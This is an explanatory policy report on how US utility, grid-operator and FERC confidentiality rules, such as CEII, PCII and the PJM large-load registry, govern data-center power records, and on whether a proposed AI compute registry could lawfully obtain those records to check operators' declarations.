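# Confidentiality of utility and grid records on data centers, and whether an AI compute registry could use them

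## Which records show how much power a data center uses, and who holds them?

Electric utilities, grid operators and regulators in the United States keep records of how much power a large data center has requested, how much its supplier has agreed to deliver and how much it uses. Outsiders can read few of these records in full. Federal rules on infrastructure security, the practice of state utility commissions, privacy law, the law on official statistics and private nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) each restrict who may see some of the records or what the holder may do with them. These restrictions would affect a proposed government compute registry, in which operators of large AI computing clusters would declare where their clusters are, who owns them and how large they are. Because chips need electricity, the registry could check these declarations against power records, but whether it could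 lawfully obtain a record would depend on the type of record.

A data center is a facility that houses and runs large computer systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) estimates that US data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity, and cites projections of up to 12 percent by 2028. The biggest sites, which the industry calls hyperscale, exceed 100 megawatts, roughly the demand of 80,000 households, and some new ones reach 1,000 megawatts. An electricity supplier has to plan for a customer of that size years ahead, and most of the records come from that planning.

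### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and IT load

A megawatt measures the rate at which a site draws power, and a megawatt-hour is the energy used by drawing one megawatt for an hour. A data center that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses 876,000 megawatt-hours in a year. A site that draws 200 megawatts for half the year and sits idle for the other half uses the same amount, though it may hold twice the equipment. Estimating the size of a cluster therefore requires its peak draw in megawatts, while the total in megawatt-hours shows how heavily the operator has used it.

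Neither figure separates the power used by the computing equipment, called the IT load, from the power used by the rest of the facility, most of which goes to cooling. The split is usually measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the facility's total power divided by its IT load. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a small data center where half the power goes to the machines, for a PUE of 2. Dividing facility power by PUE gives the IT load, so a 100-megawatt site with a PUE of 1.25 has an IT load of 80 megawatts. Jess Maksimov's *Information Is Power*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, puts the IT share at 60 to 95 percent of facility power (a PUE between about 1.67 and 1.05). With only a utility reading of 100 megawatts, the IT load could therefore be anywhere between 60 and 95 megawatts.

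The utility cannot narrow that range alone, because its meter sits at the edge of the site and measures only the total. The operator has to supply the PUE, which changes with the weather and the workload, so an annual average is only a rough guide to a single peak hour. IT load includes storage, networking gear, general-purpose processors and idle servers as well as AI chips. The Congressional Research Service cites an Electric Power Research Institute estimate that AI accounted for 10 to 20 percent of data center energy in 2024. That share has presumably grown, but a large power draw still does not prove that a site holds an AI cluster.

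### From the first request to full operation

A developer planning an AI campus that will eventually need 300 megawatts begins by asking for a connection, usually from the local utility. The request states where the site is, how much power it will need at most and when. Engineers then study whether the existing lines, substations and power plants can carry the new load, and what would have to be built if they cannot. Who does the study depends on the region and the voltage, according to *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report on connecting large customers. In the report's example, a 10-megawatt customer on low-voltage lines in the Midwest would probably need one study by the distribution utility and another by the transmission owner, which may be a different company. Those companies would then have to coordinate the results with MISO, which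 runs the region's transmission grid and power market, so information from one request can end up with three organizations.

The request and the study show the intended peak, often long before anyone installs a chip. American Transmission Company, a grid owner whose guide Kahrl and Frick cite, expects planning and studies to take 6 to 18 months, and construction to take at least 18 months and possibly 60 if the connection needs a line extension. But a request shows only what is intended, and Kahrl and Frick count speculative requests and duplicate projects among the main difficulties for forecasters.

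A peak figure also leaves out how demand changes from second to second. Maksimov writes that a training run, in which a developer builds or refines a model, can make demand jump or drop in under a second, while inference (running a finished model for its users) draws lower and steadier power. Grid engineers want this detail, and on May 4, 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, issued its highest level of alert and urged grid companies to collect detailed information on computing loads. NERC's standards do not bind data centers themselves, so the contents of a study file depend a good deal on what the utility requires as a condition of connecting.

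If the developer goes ahead, it signs an electric service agreement, the contract between a utility and one large customer. The agreement sets the contracted capacity, the most power the utility has agreed to supply, which usually rises each year. The 300-megawatt campus might be entitled to 60 megawatts in its first year and 60 more each year until it reaches 300 in the fifth. Many of these contracts go to the state commission, which regulates retail electricity rates. In Minnesota, the utility files the agreement, the public may comment, and the Public Utilities Commission approves, modifies or rejects it at a public meeting, according to the commission's fact sheet *Electric Service Agreements*.

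The agreement is the best record of a data center's planned scale, because both parties have a financial stake in the amount of power it specifies. That amount is still a maximum, and Kahrl and Frick note that a large customer can fall short of it by taking the full amount late, using less than expected, or closing soon after opening. In the thirteen states with fully competitive retail markets, the records may also be split between two companies, because a customer there can buy energy from one and have another deliver it.

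Meanwhile the utility adds the campus to its load forecast, the estimate of future demand that it and the grid operator use to decide which plants and lines the region needs. The utility passes information about individual projects to the grid operator this way, but forecasters may leave out a project until it reaches some milestone, and may leave out a customer entirely if it accepts interruptible service. The public typically sees only a total for an area, and nobody can work out the campus's 300 megawatts from that total unless the campus is the only large customer there.

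Once the campus switches on, the utility's meter records how much power it draws, and the billing system turns the readings into monthly energy use and peak demand. These are the only records in the sequence based on measurements, since the request and the contract both start from a figure the developer supplied. The company that serves the customer holds the readings, and the grid operator is further removed from the customer. Exelon (2026), the parent of several utilities, wrote in a March paper for PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic, that the suppliers have the direct relationships with customers and that PJM has no authority to order an individual retail customer to cut its demand.

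A utility meter can understate a site's power use. A site that consumes 300 megawatts registers as 200 if it gets the other 100 from its own gas turbines "behind the meter", meaning on the customer's side. Grid operators have historically had little ability to monitor such generation, according to Kahrl and Frick. Backup generators have the same effect for shorter periods. Maksimov describes events in Texas and on the eastern grid in which demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts as data centers switched to backup power. To a grid operator, this looks like a shutdown, though the computers may have kept running. Utility records also may not identify who owns the chips. In a colocation data center, several companies rent space for their machines, and one utility account can cover all of them, so the name on the bill may not be the chip owner's.

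Federal agencies hold less information about any single site. Retail contracts and meter readings mostly stay with utilities and the states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, and it receives filings from utilities and from every regional grid operator except Texas's ERCOT, which is largely outside its jurisdiction. On June 18, 2026, FERC opened proceedings on large loads with each of the grid operators it regulates (National Law Review, *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load*, 2026). The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal statistical agency for energy, is testing a voluntary survey of data centers.

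The companies' own publications do not supply the missing figures either. In a 2024 review cited by Maksimov, Eric Masanet and colleagues found that only two of thirteen major operators of AI data centers, Meta and Apple, regularly reported their data centers' electricity use separately from the rest of the business. A single corporate total for a company like Amazon can combine the electricity use of data centers, warehouses and grocery stores.

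### What "confidential" can mean

People use the word "confidential" for three different restrictions on these records. The first keeps information from the public. The Minnesota commission, for example, receives a utility's full agreement but may classify the customer's load estimate as a trade secret and withhold it from everyone else. The second restricts passing information along. A utility that has signed an NDA may have promised to get the data center's approval before it answers an agency's questions. The third restricts how an agency uses information it already has. Under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), an agency may use data collected under the law's confidentiality pledge only for statistical purposes, so its staff could not use an operator's true consumption to penalize the operator for a false declaration.

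Secrecy from the public is the restriction that reporters and residents run into, but it matters least to a registry. When the contracted capacity is redacted in a published agreement, the commission's own staff often have the number. A registry would need an unredacted copy but would not need to publish it. The redaction does not determine whether the commission may share that copy. Even a lawful transfer could come with terms that rule out enforcement, leaving the registry with evidence of a false declaration that it could not act on.

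### The compute registry as a proposal

The idea that regulators should know where large concentrations of AI chips are and who owns them goes back at least to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which also recommended that governments limit their oversight to industrial-scale computing and protect privacy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, is much stricter. It would give each country 120 days to submit a register of every cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and require updates at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. Governments would check these declarations against chip makers' sales records, satellite images, inspections and power consumption.

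Power records are useful only for the upper end of that range. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 16 of them draw about 11 kilowatts, which no utility would treat as a large load. Rules for large loads often start at 50 to 100 megawatts, and 50 megawatts would run about 70,000 H100s if cooling and other equipment used no power. A registry that relied on large-load records would miss all but the biggest clusters.

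Utility records are useful for those big clusters because the declaring operator doesn't make them, and the utility has to measure correctly to bill correctly. An operator that declares an IT load of 50 megawatts while its utility charges it for a peak of 300 would have to explain the difference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats power draw, read together with knowledge of on-site generation, as a relatively unintrusive way to confirm that chips are not running a large training job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that facilities already have power meters and describes the readings as a coarse proxy for computing activity. "Coarse" seems right, because a meter misses some of what happens behind it and PUE varies widely.

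The draft treaty adds that electricity data are generally less sensitive than other intelligence sources and so easier to share. That may be true between governments that would otherwise rely on spies and satellites, but it does not remove the obstacles in the United States, where utilities have promised their customers confidentiality and state commissions have sealed records.

No US law creates a compute registry as of December 2026. The federal government came closest under President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a potential large-scale computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The department's proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), called for quarterly reports that would also cover plans for the following six months. It would have kept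 the reports confidential under the Defense Production Act, so only officials could have read them. The Trump administration has since repealed the order, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a commentary by the law firm Jenner & Block.

The closest pending bill is S. 5054, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2026. It would require data centers with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more to report each year their monthly megawatt-hours, peak megawatts, average PUE, behind-the-meter generation and long-term power contracts. An official could estimate IT load from those figures. The Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), acting jointly, could also request the same information from the utility, as could a state that chose to collect the reports itself, and no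 NDA could block the request. An operator that knowingly filed a false report would face a penalty of up to $100,000 a day, but the bill sets no penalty for a utility that ignores a request.

The bill would create much of what a registry needs, including a cross-check, but for electricity and water. Operators would not have to declare how many chips they have, how much computing power those chips provide or who owns them. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, judged the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends. A companion bill, S. 5061, would create a public registry of frontier AI models, but not of the clusters that train them.

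The other bills would require less. H.R. 9183 and its Senate counterpart, S. 4727, would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impacts to the EPA each year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The EPA would post the reports without confidential commercial information. Senator Dick Durbin's bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4213* (2026), concerns operators' reports of energy and water use, and the U.S. House's *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) concerns what developers must disclose before they build. The American Institute of Physics's bill-tracking page, *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), lists another House proposal, for a Commerce Department survey of the resources data centers consume. All of these bills will lapse if Congress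 does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

A future registry would be choosing among these records:

| Record | Main holders | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Load request and grid study | Utility; transmission owner or grid operator where it takes part | Site, requested peak in megawatts and start date, for a project that may never go ahead |
| Electric service agreement | Utility and customer; state commission where the utility must file it | Contracted capacity in megawatts, usually year by year; a ceiling on use |
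| Load forecast | Utility; grid operator | Expected future demand, typically public only as area totals |
| Meter and billing data | Utility or competing retailer | Megawatt-hours and peak megawatts at the site's edge, without power generated behind the meter |
| Filings on large loads | FERC | Mostly rules and terms for connection, seldom one customer's use |
| Survey responses | EIA | Consumption as the operators themselves report it |
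| PUE and internal readings | Data center operator | The split between IT load and everything else |

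## What does FERC's protection of critical infrastructure information cover, and can another agency obtain it?

Grid diagrams and planning models are often labeled Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII), a label FERC and the Energy Department use for technical detail that could help someone attack the energy system. The label keeps a record from the public, but another federal agency can obtain the record fairly easily if one of its employees signs a form and a FERC manager approves the request. Still, access to FERC's files would seldom give a compute registry the figures it needs, because few of the records that show a data center's size meet the definition of CEII, and the federal rules protect only copies held by the federal government.

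### From Order No. 630 to Order No. 833

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, FERC removed documents with detailed specifications of critical infrastructure from its public files and its online library. Anyone who wanted to see one had to request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal law on public access to government records. FOIA would usually have exempted such documents, so landowners, engineers and researchers with a legitimate need had no dependable way to see them. FERC created one in Order No. 630, for what it then called Critical Energy Infrastructure Information (CEII). FERC's *Industry Guide to Filing CEII*, which dates the order to February 21, 2003, instructed companies to sort their filings into four categories: public, "non-Internet public", CEII and privileged. FERC wrote the rule under its general powers over electricity and natural gas, so it covered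 pipelines as well as power lines.

The FAST Act (U.S. Congress, 2015), a transportation law, added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in December 2015. The section introduced a new term, "critical electric infrastructure information", which includes the older category. The act gave FERC a year to write rules on designating such information, punishing unauthorized disclosure and helping its holders share it voluntarily. FERC issued them in Order No. 833, *Regulations Implementing FAST Act Section 61003* (2016). The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, and the grid operator MISO objected to including all of the older category in the new one. FERC replied that the statute's definition includes the older category, and it put both under one set of procedures and one acronym.

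That version is still in force. In June 2026, six grid operators (known as ISOs or RTOs), two of them Canadian, and eight utilities asked FERC to strengthen it, in Indicated ISOs/RTOs and Transmission Owners' *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information* (2026). They note that FERC has not updated the rule since 2016, and they want stricter and more uniform NDAs but see no need to change the definition of CEII. FERC does not appear to have acted on the petition as of December 2026. It is renewing the information collection behind its CEII request form and plans no changes, according to PRIA's *FERC Updates Data Rules for Reliable Power Grid Operations*, a website's summary of federal notices.

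### What counts as CEII

The rule itself, section 388.113 of title 18 of the Code of Federal Regulations, appears as FERC's *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)*. It contains both definitions. The older one, for critical *energy* infrastructure information, covers "specific engineering, vulnerability, or detailed design information" about existing or proposed critical infrastructure, if the information meets four conditions:

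- It gives details of how energy is produced, generated, transported, transmitted or distributed.
- It could help someone plan an attack on critical infrastructure.
- FOIA exempts it from mandatory disclosure.
- It does more than give the infrastructure's general location.

The first condition does not mention consumption. A customer's power usage figure does not obviously describe the production or delivery of energy, though a utility could argue that it does when the customer is large enough to affect how the grid runs.

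The newer definition, for critical *electric* infrastructure information, covers any unclassified information "related to" critical electric infrastructure, provided that FERC or the Secretary of Energy has designated the information. Critical electric infrastructure means a system or asset of the bulk-power system, roughly the high-voltage grid and the power plants that keep it stable, whose loss would harm national security, economic security, or public health or safety. This definition is looser about content than the older one, with no separate test of usefulness to an attacker, and FERC conceded in Order No. 833 that it might cover information the older definition leaves out. But FERC rejected industry associations' request to presume that all information about compliance with reliability standards is CEII, because that could lead it to treat all infrastructure information as CEII, critical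 or not.

FERC's program and the statute cover only information that a federal agency has generated or received. In Order No. 833, FERC said it cannot designate information as CEII if its staff look it up in an outside database without taking a copy. FERC's rule therefore doesn't cover a substation diagram in a utility's own files, even if it covers an identical copy at FERC. Utilities and grid operators commonly call both copies CEII and protect their own under tariffs and private agreements. Most requests for CEII seem to go to them rather than to FERC. FERC reported in 2016 that it received about 200 requests a year, while Indicated ISOs/RTOs and Transmission Owners put the recent annual figure for New York's grid operator alone at between 1,421 and 2,461.

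### Submission, designation and expiry

A transmission owner might file a planning study with FERC that includes a diagram of the substation feeding a new 300-megawatt campus. Under FERC's rule, the company must mark the sensitive pages as CEII in bold capitals, add the words "DO NOT RELEASE", and explain how the information on them meets the definition. It must also propose how long the protection should last and supply a redacted version for the public. If other parties have a right to intervene in the case, the company must propose a protective agreement that lets them see the full document. If it doesn't justify the CEII label, FERC may refuse to protect the material and may then publish it.

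FERC puts the filing in its nonpublic files, normally without deciding at this stage whether the diagram is CEII. It receives more than 7,000 such submissions a year and judged that reviewing each one on arrival would take too much work, so an official called the CEII Coordinator examines a record when someone requests it or when FERC is considering releasing it. Many documents marked CEII have therefore had no official review, and the mark shows only that the filer considered them CEII. Powerex, an electricity trading company, warned FERC during the rulemaking that filers may tend to apply the label too widely.

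Only FERC and the Energy Department can designate CEII. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked for a general designation that other agencies could apply to their own records, but FERC concluded that the statute did not allow it. FERC did confirm that other agencies may protect grid information in their custody and may consult the Coordinator about it. A compute registry in another department therefore could not designate an operator's declaration as CEII and would need another legal basis for keeping it confidential.

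A designation lasts up to five years, and FERC can renew it only by a specific decision. Pipeline companies wanted protection for as long as a pipeline exists, but FERC rejected this as inconsistent with the statute. After a designation expires, FERC still keeps the document in its nonpublic files until the Coordinator removes the designation, and the submitter gets at least five business days to comment before that happens. FERC can also remove a designation before it expires if disclosure could no longer harm the security or reliability of energy infrastructure.

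While the designation stands, FOIA does not require release of the document, and no federal, state, local or tribal authority may release it under its own open-records law. A state commission that receives CEII from FERC can therefore refuse a request for it under state law. These provisions of section 215A concern public release. They do not forbid transfers between agencies, and the U.S. Congress told FERC to make voluntary sharing easier. The section does not require a holder of CEII to give it to a government body, but another law could. The section also does not authorize withholding information from Congress or from the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office.

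Another clause bars lawsuits over sharing or receiving information in compliance with the section's CEII provisions. This might reassure a utility that wants to cooperate but fears its customer would sue. The utility would still have to show that the record is CEII and that it followed the sharing rules, and an ordinary bill or power contract probably would not qualify as CEII.

### How people outside FERC obtain it

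A researcher or consultant applies to the Coordinator in writing. The application must explain what work depends on the information, why that work is impossible without it, whether other information would do, and how long the applicant needs it. The Coordinator weighs the applicant's need against the sensitivity of the record. FERC gives the company that submitted the record at least five business days to comment, and at least five business days' notice before releasing it over the company's objection. An applicant who is refused can appeal to FERC's General Counsel within 20 business days and then go to a federal district court, where the judge examines the documents in private.

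Successful applicants must also sign an NDA. They may use the information only for the purpose in their request and discuss it only with other authorized recipients. They must store it securely and return or destroy it when FERC asks, and FERC may audit their compliance. The penalties in FERC's *Non-disclosure Agreements* include suspension from appearing before FERC and criminal fines of up to $25,000 per day for each offense. The grid operators that petitioned in 2026 still consider the process too lenient. Indicated ISOs/RTOs and Transmission Owners complain that FERC has summarily dismissed objections to poorly justified requests, and that no company officer has to certify that a recipient is following the security terms.

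Federal employees acting within the scope of their jobs can get CEII directly from FERC's staff without the written statement of need required of other requesters. Any FERC employee at or above the level of division director can rule on the request. The requesting employee signs an acknowledgment that their agency will protect the information as FERC does and will refer any requests for it back to FERC. The current form, FERC's *Critical Energy / Electric Infrastructure Information Federal Agency Acknowledgment and Agreement* (2025), also cites a general statute on transfers between agencies. An earlier version, FERC (2020), quotes the relevant provision, under which the laws and penalties against unlawful disclosure apply to the receiving agency's staff just as they did to the staff of the agency that first obtained the information.

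In 2016, the American Public Power Association objected to this openness, arguing that information about cyber threats did not belong in a system that allowed "potentially involuntary access by any federal employee". FERC found no support for the argument in the statute and said it would judge each request on its own facts. A federal registry would thus have a recognized way to request the information, but no right to receive it.

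FERC's rule on voluntary sharing also lets it share CEII without a request. The recipients can be other federal agencies, state, local and tribal authorities, NERC, and the owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure. The head of a FERC office decides whether to share after consulting the Coordinator. FERC normally gives submitters at least five business days' notice, but it can share first and notify them afterward in some cases, such as law enforcement or an urgent threat. Every recipient signs either an NDA or the federal acknowledgment. A state-run registry could receive CEII this way. FERC kept a separate NDA for state agencies because it adds to the statute's protection.

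The terms would determine how the registry could use the information. The NDA for private applicants limits use to the purpose of the request, while the rule's description of the federal acknowledgment mentions only protection and the referral of requests. But FERC may add restrictions on use when it shares CEII voluntarily. A registry that planned to penalize false declarations would want FERC to agree to that purpose in writing beforehand. It would also need permission to show the evidence to the accused operator, because the operator may have no right to see a utility's diagram.

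The sanctions in section 215A target the two agencies that can designate CEII. If employees knowingly and willfully disclose CEII without authorization, FERC can dismiss them or refer them for prosecution, and it may refer its commissioners to the Energy Department's inspector general.

### The Energy Department's parallel rule

The Energy Department proposed its own CEII procedures in the Federal Register (2018) and completed them in March 2020. They are now section 1004.13 of title 10, the Department of Energy's *Critical electric infrastructure information* (2024). The rule covers the whole department except FERC and uses FERC's criteria for what qualifies. The department's CEII Coordinator may delegate daily work to the head of the EIA, but a survey answer about electricity use would still have to meet the definition of CEII before anyone could designate it.

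The procedures differ in several ways:

| Step | FERC | Energy Department |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on designation | Usually when someone requests the record | As soon as practicable, and always before release |
| Usual notice to the submitter before sharing | At least 5 business days | At least 10 business days |
| Request from outside the federal government | FERC weighs need against sensitivity | Applicant must also show that release serves national security |
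| Voluntary submission that fails the definition | FERC may release it after notice, unless another exemption applies | Department returns or destroys it if the submitter asks, subject to federal records law |

The Department of Energy handles federal agencies' requests for CEII much as FERC does, and requires the same kind of signed acknowledgment. It evaluates each request in light of the agency's program and the facts. It may share CEII so that an agency can carry out its "specific jurisdictional responsibilities", and may restrict how the agency uses it. FERC's rule on voluntary sharing contains a similar phrase. A registry could point to such a responsibility if Congress had told it to verify operators' declarations, but it would have a much weaker case if it collected declarations on its own initiative.

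### Is a data center critical electric infrastructure?

Under the text of the law, a data center is normally a customer of critical electric infrastructure, not part of it. The infrastructure must belong to the bulk-power system, which the Energy Department's rule defines as the facilities and control systems needed to run an interconnected transmission network, plus the energy from power plants needed to keep that network reliable. The definition excludes local distribution equipment. A data center draws power from the network, which can operate without it.

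A large customer can still have obligations to the grid. In a proposal to FERC on connecting loads above 20 megawatts, the Department of Energy (2025) notes that Congress authorized reliability standards for "all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system". A campus connected at high voltage is plausibly a user, although NERC's current standards do not bind data centers. Being a user does not make it infrastructure, however, and section 215A refers separately to critical electric infrastructure and to its users.

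The statute also separates military sites from the grid equipment that serves them. The Secretary of Energy can designate a facility that is critical to national defense and vulnerable to losing power from an outside supplier. The lines and substations serving it then become "defense critical electric infrastructure", unless the facility's owner owns or operates them. A designated data center would still be a customer, not part of that infrastructure. The definition of CEII also does not mention this defense category, so the designation would not by itself make the site's records CEII.

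Some equipment on a campus might qualify on its own. A private substation connected to the transmission network could be part of the bulk-power system, and so could an on-site power plant that the grid relies on. The older definition also uses the broader term "critical infrastructure", which doesn't have to be electrical, so a data center that supports hospitals or emergency services might well fit. But the information would still have to describe how energy is produced or delivered, which the number of AI chips in a hall and the name of their owner do not.

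### Five records under the definition

A site address is the easiest case, because the rule excludes information that simply gives a general location. In Order No. 833, FERC confirmed that names and locations are generally not CEII but allowed for exceptions. The location of a spare transformer in storage might qualify, for example, because the public may not know it. A company that wants this protection has to explain why the location is not already public, which would be hard for a large data center because neighbors can see the building.

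**Contracted capacity** is probably not CEII. It is a commercial term, and knowing that a campus may draw 300 megawatts reveals nothing about how the substation or lines are built. A utility could argue that the figure is vulnerability information, since the sudden loss of a very large customer can disturb the grid. That argument has some merit for a load of 1,000 megawatts or more, but the number alone doesn't tell an attacker how to cause the loss. The usual objection to releasing contracted capacity is commercial confidentiality. FERC also seldom holds the contract.

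A **substation diagram** is the strongest candidate for protection. It shows in detail how the transformers, switches and lines that deliver energy connect, and an attacker could use it to choose which equipment to disable. FERC instructs transmission utilities to file the maps and diagrams in Form No. 715, its form for transmission planning data, as CEII. The case is weaker for a small substation that serves one private customer, because its failure might harm nobody else. A registry could use the transformer ratings on the diagram to estimate the site's maximum demand, but only roughly, because utilities often install spare capacity.

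**Load in a power-flow model.** A power-flow model calculates how much electricity each line carries, given power plant output and the demand at each point on the network. The campus might appear in it as 300 megawatts at one connection point. FERC's instructions treat the base cases for these models, also part of Form No. 715, as CEII, which makes sense because a full model can show which failures would overload the rest of the system. According to Indicated ISOs/RTOs and Transmission Owners, a group of eastern grid planners warned in 2020 that advances in technology had made such data more dangerous, but FERC left its request form unchanged.

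The registry would need only one number from the model, which may not be CEII once separated from it. The rule requires filers to separate protected material from the rest where feasible, and FERC explained in Order No. 833 that an analysis based on CEII does not automatically become CEII. It does if it contains protected information or could reasonably be expected to reveal it. A finding that the model is consistent with a demand of about 300 megawatts reveals very little about the network. The registry would still have to treat the figure cautiously, because it is an assumption about one modeled situation and a single connection point can combine several customers.

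**Protection settings** are the thresholds at which equipment disconnects itself, for instance when voltage drops. Settings for a transmission line are plausibly CEII, because they are specific engineering information that an attacker could use to work out how to trigger a shutdown. It is less clear whether the settings that make a data center switch to its backup generators are CEII. They concern the customer's own equipment, but if many sites share the same settings, one disturbance can make them all switch at once, which is a weakness of the grid. A registry could do without these settings, since they do not indicate how many chips a site contains.

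### Commercial secrets and the duty of secrecy

FERC (2024) has a separate category, "privileged," for material that is not CEII but for which someone claims a FOIA exemption. This is often Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The category depends partly on why a document is sensitive. FERC's *CEII Filing guidelines* (2020) give the example of a computer simulation of a pipeline, which may be CEII but belongs in the privileged category if it contains proprietary business information. A data center's contracted capacity would also fit the privileged category if it ever reached FERC.

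The procedures for privileged material mainly concern public release and set no five-year limit. Before making a document public, FERC gives the submitter at least five calendar days to object and, if it rejects the objection, at least five more days' notice. An agency that wanted a privileged record would have to rely on general statutes about transfers between agencies, since the shortcut for federal employees applies only to CEII. The petitioning grid operators think companies have reason to prefer ordinary confidentiality because a CEII label adds little protection and exposes people who mishandle the information to harsher consequences.

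Section 301(b) of the Federal Power Act gives FERC access to the accounts and records of the utilities it regulates. It also forbids FERC's members, officers and employees to divulge what they learn while examining those records, unless the Commission or a court directs them to. This duty could cover a billing record that an auditor saw at a utility, even if the utility had never marked it as confidential. A registry seeking that record from FERC would need a direction from the Commission itself or a court, not just the division director's approval that is enough for CEII. The prohibition covers only what FERC's personnel learn in such examinations and places no duty of secrecy on the utility.

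### Protected Critical Infrastructure Information

The Department of Homeland Security runs a program with a much stricter limit on use. Companies can voluntarily give it information about the security of critical infrastructure, which, if it qualifies, becomes Protected Critical Infrastructure Information. Congress wanted companies to report weaknesses without fearing that regulators would use the reports against them. The U.S. Code bars a state or local agency that receives the information from releasing it under open-records laws, or from giving it to anyone else without the submitter's written consent. Such an agency may use it only to protect critical infrastructure or for a criminal investigation or prosecution.

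Federal officials are similarly restricted. Without the submitter's written consent, they may use the information only for the law's protective purposes, in criminal matters, or for disclosures to Congress and its auditors. Nobody may use it directly in a civil case if the company submitted it in good faith. A registry that received an operator's load data through this program therefore could not base a civil penalty on the data, even if the data proved that the operator's declaration was false. CEII would carry such a limit only if FERC or the Energy Department included it in the terms for sharing the information.

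The restriction applies to the voluntary submission, not to every other record of the same fact. An operator could not keep its electricity use from a registry just by sending the figures to Homeland Security. A registry with legal authority to obtain the utility's meter readings could still use them as that authority allowed.

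## What do grid operators know about large loads, and whom may they tell?

FERC seldom holds the figures for a single data center, but the grid operators it regulates have begun to collect them. A grid operator learns a campus's expected peak demand, start date and growth schedule mostly from the utility, and the operator's own rules limit whom it may tell. FERC can get this information by asking. A compute registry in another federal department would usually need a law or an order compelling the operator to disclose it.

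### What PJM already receives

PJM's Operating Agreement, the contract between PJM and its member companies, gives the grid operator wide access to its members' data. In an August filing with FERC, PJM (2026) cited a clause that requires electric distributors, the companies that own the local wires, to supply "customer tracking" and load-forecasting data, along with anything else PJM needs to administer its agreements. In 2024, FERC also accepted a rule under which distributors or load-serving entities report adjustments to the load forecast. A load-serving entity supplies power to retail customers, and may be a different company from the distributor where customers can choose their supplier.

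The reported figures can be large and still reveal little about any one site. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the June 18 order that opened the large-load case against PJM, gives the example of ComEd, the utility serving Chicago. ComEd's latest request to PJM included 11,000 megawatts of additional demand by 2040, 6,000 more than in its request a year earlier.

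PJM has been trying to improve the detail behind such totals. In a January report to FERC, PJM (2026) described work with distributors and load-serving entities on ramp rates (how quickly a new customer's demand rises) and utilization (how much of its capacity the customer uses). Both numbers would be useful to a compute registry because they account for most of the gap between a campus's contracted capacity and what it draws in a given year.

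In its June order, FERC found that PJM's tariff appeared to be unjust and unreasonable, partly because it did not define a large load. FERC suggested defining one as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site that has a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, connects above 69 kilovolts, and does not share its connection with a power plant.

### The large load registry

PJM's plan for a registry grew out of a decision it announced in a board letter on January 16 (PJM, 2026). New large customers could connect without bringing their own power supply, but when power ran short, they would have to cut their demand before other customers did. To apply that rule, PJM had to know where those customers were and how much power they needed.

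Only one of about two dozen proposals won the required supermajority among PJM's members, according to *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026). That proposal relied on a voluntary registry that could match large loads with new generation. PJM's board set it aside on July 27 because it would not give enough assurance that the region could cover its shortfall. The board instead proposed to track every new customer with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, recording its location, its service area and whether it had its own supply.

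PJM's August 13 filing to FERC went further and included existing customers. It also dropped FERC's suggested exclusions for lower-voltage connections and for sites that share a connection with a power plant. This broader version would be more useful to a compute registry, since many of the largest AI clusters are already running and some have generators on site.

PJM's definition also makes it harder to hide a campus by dividing it up. The 50-megawatt threshold applies to the combined peak of all affiliated facilities within a one-mile radius. If one company built four 15-megawatt data centers on neighboring lots, PJM would treat them as a single 60-megawatt load. It would not combine the loads of unrelated neighbors, although it planned to keep studying how such clusters affect the grid.

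The load-serving entity would have to submit the information or arrange for someone else to submit it. PJM could also obtain data from the distributor and the transmission owner, and could consult the data center itself. For the 300-megawatt campus described earlier, the main entries would look like this:

| Registry entry | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Peak load and ramp schedule | 60 megawatts in the first year, rising to 300 in the fifth |
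| In-service dates | When each 60-megawatt step begins |
| Location and connection points | The utility area and every point where the campus connects to the grid |
| New capacity the customer has arranged | Megawatts of supply, with a schedule |
| Backup generation | Megawatts, fuel type and limits in the permits |
| Contracts with the load-serving entity | The terms of supply, probably including contracted capacity |
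| Telemetry specifications and control-system name | How to identify the load in the grid's monitoring systems |

These entries would combine records that utilities and state commissions usually keep in separate files. The backup figure would be especially useful because it would help an official tell a shutdown from a switch to on-site generators. The control-system name would presumably let PJM's staff link an entry to live readings, where PJM receives them.

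The registry would still omit most of the details that distinguish an AI cluster from other large loads. The fields listed in PJM's filing do not include the number of chips, their owner, the IT load or the PUE. Each entry would name the customer that buys transmission service, but that customer can be a utility. PJM could ask whether a site runs AI, since the registry would have a field for a general description of the load and PJM could add details through its manuals. But it has no obvious operational reason to ask who owns each rack.

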